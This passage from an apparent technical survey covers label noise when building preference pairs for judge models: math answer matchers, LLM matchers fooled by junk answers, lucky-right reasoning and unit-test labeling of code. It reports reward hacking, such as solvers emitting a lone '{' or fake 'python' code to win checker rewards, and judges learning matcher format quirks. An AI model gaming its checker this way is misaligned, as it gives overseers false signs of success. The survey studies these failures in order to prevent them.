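If a generator gets 900 of 1,000 solutions right, a matcher that rejects 5% of correct solutions and accepts 1% of wrong ones will reject 45 correct solutions and 99 wrong ones. Only 69% of the 144 solutions it labels incorrect are actually wrong.

In general, let p be the share of solutions that are correct, a the false-rejection rate and b the false-acceptance rate. Wrong solutions that the matcher rejects make up (1 − p)(1 − b) of the total, and correct solutions that it rejects make up pa. So

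share of "incorrect" labels that are right = (1 − p)(1 − b) / [(1 − p)(1 − b) + pa]

The table keeps b at 1% and varies the other two. A false-rejection rate of 12% corresponds to Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1, and a rate of 53% corresponds to Math-Verify on WebInstruct-verified.

| Share of correct solutions p | a = 1% | a = 5% | a = 12% | a = 53% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 88.2% |
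| 0.5 | 99.0% | 95.2% | 89.2% | 65.1% |
| 0.9 | 91.7% | 68.8% | 47.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.99 | 50.0% | 16.7% | 7.7% | 1.9% |

A stronger generator raises p and lowers recall, which moves a team down and to the right in the table. The previous section recommended newer generators for their realistic mistakes, but that advice holds only if the problems are hard enough to keep p well below 0.9 or the checker is much better than a set of rules.

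Labels of "correct", by contrast, become more reliable as p rises. The fraction of them that are right is p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b], which with the same matcher is 99.9% at p = 0.9 but only 91% at p = 0.1. Chosen solutions are therefore less reliable on very hard problems, and rejected solutions are less reliable on easy ones.

The TinyV study measured how often solutions labeled incorrect were actually correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote four solutions to each problem in Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 problems. A rule-based matcher marked 226,000 solutions incorrect. Two language models then compared these with the reference answers and agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. In the CN_K12 subset, more than half of the solutions marked incorrect were correct.

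This roughly matches the formula's prediction. Four solutions to each of 250,000 problems make a million solutions. If nearly all of them had a boxed answer, about 139,000 were wrong and 861,000 correct, and rejecting 87,000 of the correct ones means a false-rejection rate of about 10%. That is ordinary for a rule-based matcher. The result looks alarming only because the generator was right about 86% of the time.

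If p = 0.9, a = 5%, b = 1% and solutions are drawn at random, about 69% of pairs contain one correct and one wrong solution with the right labels. Nearly all the others contain two correct solutions, one of which the matcher marked wrong. Pairs with reversed labels require two errors and make up less than 0.1%. Most faulty pairs therefore have no right verdict, but the judge still gets a reward of 1 for choosing one solution and 0 for choosing the other.

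The filter for mixed outcomes makes the effect of matcher errors worse. It is meant to remove problems that the generator always solves. But if the matcher wrongly rejects each correct solution with probability 5%, the chance that it rejects at least one of eight is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With 20 solutions, it is 64%. When this happens, the problem stays in the set and all its pairs are faulty. A cap on pairs per problem does not help, because it gives such a problem the same weight as a genuinely difficult one.

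This calculation assumes that the matcher's errors are independent, but they are not. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a matcher's failures on eight attempts at the same problem, although shared difficulty may explain some of it. If the reference answer has an awkward form, the matcher may reject every correct solution. The problem then drops out as unsolved, which wastes it but creates no bad pairs. The real share of falsely mixed problems is therefore probably below 34%. Even so, a problem with seven accepted solutions and one rejected solution is worth checking again before it enters the training set.

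### Using a language model as the matcher

A language model can recognize that 45° equals π/4, so many teams use one to compare final answers. Usually, rules check every solution first, and the model checks only those the rules reject. This reduces the number of model calls and keeps the rules' acceptances, which are reliable.

Huang and colleagues tested many such models. The best, general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for this task, raised recall on Skywork-OR1 from 0.88 to 0.98, while precision fell from 0.99 to 0.98. On DeepScaleR, it raised recall from 0.94 to 0.99. Small general-purpose models helped less, typically by about three points. A model can do much worse alone than in a hybrid. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH problems in which a rule-based matcher wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct solutions and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model wrongly rejected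 16.2% of correct solutions and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Language models are also easy to fool. Huang and colleagues replaced the final answers to 471 problems with junk, such as a single bracket, random characters or a sentence claiming to explain the answer, and counted how often each model accepted it:

| Matcher | Fake explanation | Empty symbols | Random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 77.9% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
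| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61.6% | 29.7% | 9.8% |
| general-verifier | 28.5% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The matcher with the best recall was among those that accepted junk fairly often. Within some model families, larger models accepted less junk, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B still accepted 37.8% of the fake explanations. xVerify outputs a verdict without writing reasoning first. Huang and colleagues think this protects it, because junk text has no chain of reasoning to disrupt.

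These weaknesses are most dangerous when a solver trains against the matcher. In one of their runs, after about 450 updates, a solver began to output a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which earned full reward, and its real accuracy collapsed. Sampling solutions once and labeling them afterward is much safer, because the generator isn't trained on the matcher's rewards. The remaining risk is that the matcher accepts some wrong answers, which puts wrong solutions on the chosen side.

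Pair builders have another advantage over people who train solvers because they can throw solutions away. They can label a solution correct only if the rules accept it, label it incorrect only if both the rules and a model reject it, and discard the rest. One such model, general-verifier, recognized 80% to 93% of the correct solutions that Math-Verify had missed. If the model recognizes 80% of them, a false-rejection rate of 5% falls to 1%. By the table above, the share of "incorrect" labels that are right then rises from 69% to 92% at p = 0.9. This method loses some solutions and takes a little extra computation.

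### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A perfect matcher with a perfect reference can still produce a bad label. Here is another attempt at Nora's problem:

- **Solution C.** The packs hold 5 × 8 = 40 pens. Nora gives away 3 × 6 = 19 pens. She has 40 − 19 = 22 left. Answer: 22.

Both 19 and the final subtraction are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the matcher labels C correct. C might be paired with a solution that finds 40 and 18 correctly but then writes 40 − 18 = 21. A judge that checks every step finds two errors in C and one in the other solution, prefers the other solution, and gets a reward of 0.

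C's label is not an error if "correct" means that the final answer is right. But if a judge is supposed to learn from the pair how to check work, C is a false acceptance, and the low values of b reported above do not include it.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified such solutions by hand. They used the outputs of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned from final-answer rewards alone, and recorded 131 cases of six kinds:

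| Kind of fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2, 3 and concludes "for all n" | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct answer after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
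| Harmless error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the problem asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

These faults are not equally serious. A teacher might take off one point for the unchecked division and give no credit for a miracle step. Measured rates therefore depend heavily on what counts as a flaw. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses an audit prompt that lists guessing, arithmetic errors, misused theorems and skipped steps as flaws. Counting skipped steps would mark many solutions as flawed that mathematicians consider fine.

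Mang and colleagues also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 problems. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning was 13.8% for GPT-5, 29.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 42.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 48% for o4-mini. These rates are not typical, because the team chose problems that the small Qwen model had sometimes answered correctly but never by sound reasoning. Each percentage is also based on fewer than 30 solutions. The rates do show that faulty reasoning behind right answers was not limited to small models.

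Mang and colleagues consider memorized answers a likely contributor to miracle steps. They made the small model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. Blind guessing cannot explain this, since the answers were things like integers up to 999 or algebraic formulas. Popular problem sets, which pair builders use most, therefore carry a higher risk of miracle steps.

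Guessing does matter for multiple-choice questions, such as those in ReClor, one of J4R's two problem sources. Suppose a generator knows the answer to 40% of questions and picks one of four options at random for the rest. It gets 40% + 15% = 55% right, so more than a quarter of the solutions labeled correct are lucky guesses with made-up reasoning.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

One remedy is to have other models read the whole solution. Agreement among several checkers works well for comparing final answers (the two-model check in the TinyV study was 99.5% accurate), but less well for checking reasoning, because models tend to miss the same things. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the combined votes of nine leading models carried only about as much information as those of two independent voters. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports that three models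 that audited solutions rarely objected to planted errors that left the final answer right.

Another approach is to label every step. People can do this, but it is expensive and they often disagree. ProcessBench, a test in which experts mark the first wrong step, discarded 30% of its annotated solutions for low agreement. A common automatic method estimates whether a step is sound by letting a model continue from it many times and counting how often the model reaches the reference answer. This needs many samples per step, and it repeats the answer matcher's false rejections because it uses the same matcher. A model that has memorized the answer can also reach it from a bad step.

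In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each solution 16 times without seeing the reference answer, then took a majority vote on every step. When they did show it the reference answer, the model tended to pass flawed steps if the solution's final answer was right and fault sound steps if it was wrong. On 788 steps that the team labeled by hand, the majority vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. Voting removes occasional errors but not those the model makes every time.

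Formal verification avoids asking a model at all. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, used programs that check logical steps exactly. Here is their example in outline. The premises are "if A then B", "if B then C", and A. The task is to decide whether C follows, which it does. A model argues:

1. From "if A then B" and A, we get B.
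2. From B and "if A then B", we get C.

To check a step, the program looks for a case in which everything the step relies on is true but its conclusion is false. Step 1 has no such case, so it is valid. Step 2 has one, in which A and B are true and C is false, because the model cited the wrong premise. An answer matcher would have marked the whole solution correct, since C does follow from the premises, but the program finds the bad step with almost no computation.

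Kamoi and colleagues labeled 40,000 steps in this way, taken from logic puzzles and formal proofs about grade-school problems, and trained two small models to recognize wrong steps. The models also got better at recognizing wrong steps in ordinary math. On ProcessBench, the chance that the Qwen2.5-7B model ranked a random correct step above a random wrong one rose from 75.9% to 85.8%.

Formal verification is limited because most math solutions are in plain language and have to be translated before a program can check them. A proof checker certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement matches the original problem. Gupta and Joshi mention a system that translates answers automatically and then proves them. Of the answers it approved, 84.5% were correct, which is well below the precision of a plain answer matcher. For now, formal verification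 is best suited to producing separate training data about reasoning, and a majority vote on steps is a more practical way to filter chosen solutions in plain language.

### What noisy labels do to training

Most research on this question concerns solvers, models that train to produce correct answers. A useful result from that work is that if errors are random, the training signal shrinks by the factor

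J = 1 − a − b

With a = 5% and b = 1%, J is 0.94, so the solver learns almost as fast as with perfect labels. Solvers can tolerate far more label noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH problems after training with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed at 30%.

Real checkers make systematic errors, which can be worse than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained solvers on sums of decimal numbers, where a perfect checker is easy to build, and then added specific faults to the checker. Rejecting correct answers that used a certain LaTeX bracket only delayed learning, because the model learned to avoid the bracket. Accepting any answer that contained the word "Certainly" held accuracy at 64.3%. Accepting any answer that contained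 the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, as the model began to write fake code with made-up results. Very few solutions contained "python" when training began, so the checker's initial error rate did not predict the collapse.

False rejections still hurt solvers. In the TinyV study, adding a second check by a small model raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5%. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points with their hybrid matcher. Wrong reference answers did more lasting harm in another experiment from the survey. Replacing the references with the model's own wrong answers lowered scores by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked. For tasks without a reference answer, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a grader's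 agreement with stronger models only partly predicted how well the trained solver performed. However, very weak graders sometimes left the solver worse than before training.

Much of this, including the most dramatic failures, does not apply to judges. A solver writes the text that the checker grades, so it can learn to trigger checker errors with outputs such as "python" or "{". A judge reads pairs labeled earlier, so it cannot cause new checker errors.

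But false rejections, which do fairly little harm to a solver, are worse for a judge. With a = 5%, b = 1% and p = 0.9, the solver loses 6% of its signal, while 31% of the judge's pairs have no right verdict because both solutions are correct. If nothing visible separates the two solutions, the reward is random and the pair is merely wasted. Usually, though, their formats differ, because matchers reject particular formats. A judge that checks the mathematics perfectly and guesses between two correct solutions would earn an average reward of 0.84. It could earn close to 1 by also learning to spot the formats that the matcher rejects, such as answers in words or with an extra unit. Training would therefore push even an excellent judge to prefer answers in the formats that the matcher accepts.

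That argument follows from the arithmetic, but it still needs a direct test on judges that compare two solutions. The nearest evidence comes from models that check single solutions. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned the same 14-billion-parameter model on labels from a single check and on labels from the 16-way vote. On ProcessBench, the model that only labeled steps scored 63.9 with the single-check labels and 67.5 with the vote labels. The version that explained each verdict in writing, which is closer to a judge, improved from 59.8 to 65.7. Training on labels made with access to the reference answer gave 66.4 and 63.2, respectively, so for these models, the vote labels worked slightly better even though they were made without the answer.

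## Labeling programs by running unit tests

A checker labels a program by running it on unit tests, because programs have no final answer to match against a reference, as math solutions do, and two correct programs may not share a single line. The result is a pass rate, and a team building preference pairs must decide how high it has to be for a program to count as correct. The label's accuracy also depends on the quality of the tests.

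### From code to pass rate

The checker goes through these steps:

1. Extract the code. The generator's response usually mixes code with explanation, so the prompt asks for the program in one marked block.
2. Load it into a sandbox, an isolated process in which a faulty program cannot damage anything else, and set limits on time and memory.
3. Run every test and record the outcome: a pass, a wrong output, a crash, or a breach of the time or memory limit.
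4. Divide the number of passes by the number of tests to get the pass rate.
5. Apply a rule that turns the pass rate into a label.

Suppose a problem asks for the highest temperature in a list. A generator writes this program:

```python
def warmest(temps):
    best = 0
    for t in temps:
        if t > best:
            best = t
    return best
```

The problem has ten tests. In nine of them, the list contains at least one temperature of 0 or above, and the program returns the correct output. The tenth list is [−4, −9, −2]. The correct output is −2, but no value in the list exceeds the starting value of 0, so the program returns 0 and fails the test, which makes its pass rate 0.9.

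An answer matcher marks a solution right or wrong, while unit tests give it a pass rate that depends on which tests someone wrote. Without the frosty list, the same program would have a pass rate of 1. If five of the ten tests were frosty lists, its pass rate would be 0.5.

### Two rules for making pairs

The AceCoder pairs, some of which went into the code version of FARE, come from a rule based on thresholds. Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct write 16 programs for each question. Two programs with pass rates sᵢ and sⱼ form a pair, with program i as the chosen one, if

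sᵢ > sⱼ + 0.4, sᵢ > 0.8 and sⱼ > 0

The first condition requires a clear gap in pass rate, because a small one may not mean that one program is better. The second prevents poor programs from being used as the chosen response. The third removes programs that fail every test, often because of a small syntax error or a missing software package.

*CODESCALER* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a program as correct only if it passes every test. The two rules can treat the same program in opposite ways. Suppose the generator also writes a correct program and a poor one that returns the last temperature and passes three tests.

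| Possible pair | AceCoder's rule | CodeScaler's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program (1.0) and `warmest` (0.9) | No pair | `warmest` is rejected |
| Correct program (1.0) and poor program (0.3) | Poor program is rejected | Poor program is rejected |
| `warmest` (0.9) and poor program (0.3) | `warmest` is chosen | No pair |

Because no pass rate exceeds 1, AceCoder's rejected programs always pass fewer than 60% of their tests. A program that fails on one edge case can therefore never be rejected, although this is the kind of mistake a judge most needs to learn to find. The rule's strictness also varies with the number of tests. With five tests, a chosen program must pass them all, since 4/5 is not above 0.8, but with 16 tests, about the average in AceCoder, it may fail three.

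Zeng and colleagues obtained 307,509 pairs from 46,618 questions, an average of 6.6 per question. They report that 37.34% of all questions produced pairs, but the share is 53.5% of the 87,149 questions in the final dataset. Their percentage probably refers to the 124,006 questions they had before filtering, although the counts give 37.6% for that set.

CodeScaler's pairs use problems from DeepCoder, a set of about 24,000 problems with verified tests. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve these problems with GRPO, sampling eight programs per problem, and built the pairs from the programs the model wrote during training. They discarded programs from the first 100 of 250 training steps and obtained 52,574 pairs.

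To compare the rules, they also trained a reward model on pairs in which any program with a pass rate above 0.7 counted as correct. They used each reward model both to supply the reward while training a solver and to pick the best of eight programs. The table shows the percentage of the resulting programs that were correct.

| Benchmark | Solver training, all tests | Solver training, above 0.7 | Best of eight, all tests | Best of eight, above 0.7 |
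|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 24.80 | 24.20 | 41.29 | 40.84 |
| CodeContests | 33.94 | 35.04 | 36.82 | 35.88 |
| MBPP | 75.90 | 71.09 | 80.09 | 79.64 |
| CodeForces | 19.61 | 21.44 | 13.33 | 13.28 |
| Average | 38.56 | 37.94 | 42.88 | 42.41 |

Zhu and colleagues explain that a program with a high pass rate may still contain logical errors, so counting it as correct adds noise to the labels. This is sensible, but the results support it only weakly. In solver training, the strict rule's lead comes entirely from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. The threshold averaged higher on the other three benchmarks, 26.9 to 26.1. In picking the best of eight, the strict rule scored higher every time, but always by less than one point.

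The comparison also used DeepCoder's verified tests, which favor the strict rule. If one of 20 tests has a wrong expected output, every correct program has a pass rate of 0.95. AceCoder's rule still accepts these programs, while the strict rule labels them incorrect. A language model wrote AceCoder's tests, so some tolerance may have been the better choice there. A team with verified tests should probably use the strict rule, which also takes less compute because the checker can stop at the first failure. Computing full pass rates for AceCoder takes about 22 million test runs (87,149 questions, 16 programs each and about 16 tests per program).

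Another argument against thresholds is that a higher pass rate does not reliably mean that a program is closer to correct. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 to compare incorrect programs with a correct one for each of 392 tasks. The model separated programs that needed a small fix from those with a fundamental problem, such as the wrong algorithm or an approach that was far too slow. In 116 of the 318 tasks that had both kinds (36.5%), a program with a fundamental problem had the highest pass rate. One such program multiplied all the numbers in a grid into one enormous integer and passed 84% of its tests before it ran out of time. These results rely on one model's classifications, but the example shows how a program with a fundamental problem can still pass most of its tests.

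Li and colleagues also found that solvers gained little from partial credit. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 40.9% of test problems on the first attempt when the reward was the pass rate, compared with 40.6% when only a full pass earned a reward. Qwen3-4B did worse with partial credit, solving 44.2% instead of 46.4%.

### Wrong programs that pass

A program that fails a correct test is wrong, but one that passes every test may still have a bug that the tests miss. *Codehacks* (2025) describes an earlier study of 541,552 accepted programs for 939 contest problems, in which extra random tests exposed wrong programs for 43.1% of the problems.

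In 2023, a project called EvalPlus added many tests to MBPP and to HumanEval, a similar set of tasks. In results listed by Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4o's score fell from 92.7% with the original tests to 87.2% with the extended ones on HumanEval, and from 87.6% to 72.2% on MBPP. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MBPP in which a model's program for recognizing perfect squares ignored negative numbers. The program passed the original tests but failed the extended ones.

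In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) evaluated newer test suites on 2,000 contest problems, using human programs already known to be correct or wrong. Half of the problems have a single valid output for each input, and the other half need a special checker, often because several outputs are valid. The table gives each suite's rates of false rejection and false acceptance.

| Test suite | False rejections, ordinary problems | False acceptances, ordinary problems | False rejections, special checker | False acceptances, special checker |
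|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 1.0% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| HardTests | 1.7% | 20.8% | 13.4% | 24.6% |
| TACO | 3.5% | 16.3% | 17.3% | 14.5% |
| CodeContests+ | 4.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 16.0% |
| CodeContests++ | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 4.0% |

The first four suites accept between 14% and 25% of wrong programs. These figures make the suites look better than they are, because Shi and colleagues first removed invalid tests and repaired faulty checkers. They also built CodeContests++, which adds tests designed to break particular wrong programs that CodeContests+ had accepted. CodeContests++ therefore probably accepts more than 4% of new wrong programs.

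The rates also come from programs written by people, and models may make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues tested several models with and without the added tests. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 83.3% of problems under the old tests and 81.6% under the new ones, so about 2% of the programs that passed the old tests were wrong. For Qwen3-32B without written reasoning, the figures were 51.0% and 47.5%, so about 7% were wrong. With weaker generators, more of the chosen programs thus seem to be faulty.

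With code, the main danger is more often a wrong program on the chosen side, especially for hard problems, whereas in math it is a correct solution on the rejected side. If a generator solves a problem 20% of the time and the tests have CodeContests+'s error rates on ordinary problems, the label-error formula from the previous section implies that only 63% of programs labeled correct are actually correct. With CodeContests++'s error rates, 87% are. A judge that finds a bug the tests missed in a chosen program may then get no reward.

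### Correct programs that fail

A test can also be wrong. Many problems restrict the input, for example to graphs without cycles, and an automatically generated test may break the restriction, which can make a correct program crash or produce nonsense. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the 1.18 million generated tests in the original CodeContests and found that only 67.1% were valid. They then ran 1.72 million human-written programs on 10,166 problems. For more than 4,000 of these, the original tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs.

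A wrong expected output does the most harm when it matches a common mistake, as with a wrong reference answer in math. Otherwise the problem usually drops out of the dataset, although losing about 40% of the problems is a serious drawback.

Wrong expected outputs are most likely when there is no trusted solution to compute them. One can instead run several model-written programs on each input and take the most common output. *X-Coder* (2026) tested this on 500 problems with known outputs, using eight programs per problem, and found that 5.27% of the outputs were wrong. If these errors were independent, only about a third of suites with 20 tests would be free of them. The errors probably cluster on hard problems, so more suites would be error-free. Even so, a rule that requires passing every test can reject many correct programs when only a small share of tests are wrong.

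Problems with several valid outputs need a different kind of check. Suppose a program must put tasks in an order that respects their dependencies. With n tasks, up to n! orders can be valid, so comparing the output with one stored order would reject most correct programs. A custom checker can instead read the proposed order and verify each dependency. Wang and colleagues had a language model write such checkers for every problem in their dataset. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) describes a simpler approach, keeping a problem only if ten correct human-written programs produce identical outputs.

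Time limits cause errors in both directions. A correct program may fail if the limit is too tight or the machine is busy, and a program that is far too slow may pass if all the inputs are small. Zhu and colleagues found a problem about arranging flowers in which n could be as large as 30, but the tests stopped at n = 9. A program that tried arrangements one by one passed every test. It explores about 2¹⁵ (33,000) possibilities at n = 9, but about 2⁵⁷ at n = 30, where it would not finish in any reasonable time.

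Some programs also behave differently from one run to the next. A Python program that prints a set of words may change their order, and a program that uses random numbers may pass once by luck. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) warn in *Themis* that running times are noisy unless the environment is tightly controlled. Shi and colleagues copied the compiler setup of Codeforces, a large contest site, so that programs would behave as they had in the original contests. Another safeguard, which takes little effort, is to run each chosen program a second time and discard it if the result changes.

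Finally, a program can fail even when the reasoning behind it is sound. Fan and colleagues saw this happen when a program lacked an import, the line that loads a software library. They also found flawed reasoning followed by code that passed the tests by luck. In both cases, the label may mislead a judge that also reads the explanation, as can happen in math when wrong reasoning leads to a right answer.

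### How to build and filter a test suite

A test needs an input and an expected output. Teams usually get inputs in one of three ways. They can randomly change existing inputs, as in the original CodeContests, but many of the new inputs violate the problem's constraints. They can ask a language model to write inputs directly, but it cannot write out a graph with a million points. Or they can ask the model to write a program that generates inputs, which avoids the size limit.

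Wang and colleagues used the third method, with one model-written program to generate the inputs and another, called a validator, to check them:

1. A model reads the problem, lists the restrictions and likely mistakes, and writes the generator program with about 20 commands for different sizes and special cases.
2. A model writes the validator, which the team tests on the sample inputs in the problem statement.
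3. The validator checks every generated input and reports any broken restriction.
4. The first model uses these reports to correct its generator program.
5. A solution already known to be correct runs on the valid inputs and supplies the expected outputs.

Wang and colleagues counted the problems for which a test suite accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones. The original suites averaged 101 tests per problem. The new suites raised the count by more than 80% with an average of only 25 tests, and almost doubled it with 98. The validator still may not check a restriction if the model failed to extract it from the problem statement.

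The choice of inputs matters as much as their validity. *AutoCode* (2025) combines all small cases, large random or extreme cases, and cases designed to make slow programs time out. The small cases would catch the bug in `warmest` because they would include a list with a single negative temperature. Branch coverage, a common measure of test quality, can be complete even when the tests miss this bug. It measures how many of the program's branches the tests run, and the list [5, 3] alone runs every branch of `warmest` without revealing the error.

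Shi and colleagues had a model read each suspicious program and write a test to break it. A test counts only if its input is valid, a trusted solution handles it correctly and the suspicious program fails it. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the wrong programs that had passed the older tests, but only 23.8% when it answered without reasoning first. For preference pairs, this method would be most useful for checking the chosen programs, where undetected bugs do the most harm.

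A team without a trusted solution has to filter the tests some other way. For AceCoder, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question and proposed about 20 tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct then wrote one program per question, and Zeng and colleagues deleted every test that this program failed, along with any question left with fewer than five tests. About 61% of the original tests remained. Reward models trained on the filtered data were better at picking the best of 16 programs. The average result rose from 45.2% to 47.7% for programs by Llama-3.1-8B, and from 56.6% to 57.6% for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

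If the larger Qwen model misreads a question, this filter keeps the wrong tests and discards the correct ones, because the model's program passes the former and fails the latter. The programs in AceCoder's pairs come from a smaller model in the same family, which may well misread the question in the same way. A majority vote among many programs reduces this risk, but it tends to remove difficult tests, because the programs disagree on them. Zhu and colleagues think this is why the flower problem had no tests above n = 9.

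Filtering is easier when a collection of correct and wrong programs already exists. *AetherCode* (2025) requires each test suite to accept every correct program in its collection and reject every wrong one. Wang and colleagues publish acceptance and rejection rates for each problem, so a team can keep only the problems with reliable tests. DeepCoder requires only that each problem have at least five tests and that an official solution pass them all.

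Better tests appear to produce better reward models. Zhu and colleagues trained one version of CodeScaler on DeepCoder and another on KodCode, whose problems have tests written by GPT-4o. They used each version to train a solver on a third set of problems. The solver trained with the DeepCoder version scored higher on all three benchmarks: 24.5% against 23.8% on LiveCodeBench, 30.8% against 28.2% on CodeContests, and 16.0% against 11.6% on CodeForces. DeepCoder and KodCode also contain different problems, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

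### What unit tests do not measure

Two programs that pass every test get the same label, even if one is clear and the other is hard to read. A time limit separates fast programs from slow ones only crudely, and ordinary tests rarely reveal security flaws. This is partly an advantage for a judge meant to find errors, because the label does not mix correctness with taste as human preferences do. But the judge will not learn to recognize the other qualities of good code.

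Themis addresses this gap with more than 350,000 code pairs in eight programming languages, covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Many pairs come from changes that programmers made to public projects, with the old code as the rejected program and the new code as the chosen one. Several language models must agree on the purpose of each change, and a model then writes a request that the code could fulfill. Other pairs come from programming contests, where speed and memory use can be measured, or from code into which a model inserted bugs.

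These labels cover more than unit tests do, but most are harder to check. A project's decision to accept a change suggests that someone considered it an improvement, but no program can confirm that the new code is more readable. However, the method works on code that a checker cannot easily run. Paul and colleagues point out that self-contained programs, which unit tests usually require, are rare in real software.

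They also built a benchmark that measures how often a reward model prefers the better program on each criterion. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5% | 55.5% | 60.6% | 59.4% | 57.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 87.3% | 64.6% | 71.6% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 61.3% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
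| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

AceCodeRM, which was trained on the AceCoder pairs, does little better than guessing on speed, readability and security. CodeScaler is more versatile, but this seems to come from the Skywork model it started from, shown in the row above, which was already about as good. Training on unit-test pairs barely changed CodeScaler's accuracy on correctness on this benchmark and slightly reduced its accuracy on speed, readability and security. Themis-RM leads on every criterion, though part of its advantage may come from training on the same kind of project changes that appear in the benchmark.

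Mixed criteria can conflict, since the faster of two programs may be harder to read. Most of Themis-RM's training examples therefore include an instruction that names the criterion to apply. A judge trained on both unit-test pairs and broader code preferences would need a similar instruction to specify whether "better" means correct, fast or readable.

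## Choosing hard wrong solutions from those that models produce

After a checker labels the solutions to a problem, pair builders often have several wrong ones to choose from. If a judge already rejects a wrong solution in every judgment, it learns nothing from the pair, because GRPO gives no signal when all verdicts agree. Pair builders therefore look for hard negatives, which are wrong solutions that a judge is likely to mistake for correct ones.

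### What makes a wrong solution hard

Researchers use three measures of hardness. Closeness is how few steps, values or lines separate a wrong solution from a correct one. Generator strength is the general ability of the model that wrote the wrong solution. Acceptance is how often a judge marks the wrong solution as correct or prefers it to a correct one. Only acceptance directly matches the definition of hardness. The other two are proxies that take less work to measure but can be misleading.

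*Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) gives an example of a wrong solution that is close to correct but probably not hard to judge. John buys 4 notebooks at $3 each, gets 10% off and pays with a $20 bill. The solution correctly finds a discounted total of $10.80, but then subtracts the original $12 from $20 and answers $8. Only the last line is wrong, but it contradicts the line above, so a judge can spot the error without doing any arithmetic.

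A solution can also go wrong early and stay consistent. Suppose a problem requires the number of 3-person committees that a club of 10 can form. A model calculates 10 × 9 × 8 = 720, which wrongly treats order as mattering, and then builds five correct steps on that number. Every later value is wrong, but no line contradicts another. A judge that makes the same mistake will accept the solution.

Stronger models seem to make more errors of this second kind. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models solved problems and then marked each other's solutions as correct or incorrect, one at a time. On math problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. The comparison used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong, so different problem sets cannot explain the drop. Some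 of the accepted "errors" may have been mislabeled correct solutions, which are more common with strong generators, although the team used a language model to catch the answer matcher's mistakes. Weak generators also contradicted themselves more often, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it.

Zhou and colleagues found no clear relation between a problem's difficulty and the share of wrong solutions that models rejected, so a hard problem does not necessarily provide a hard negative. Models did accept correct solutions less often on harder problems. The checking model often solved the problem itself, got it wrong and then faulted a correct solution that disagreed, which happened in 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems. A pair can therefore be difficult to judge because of its correct solution, even when the error in the other one is obvious.

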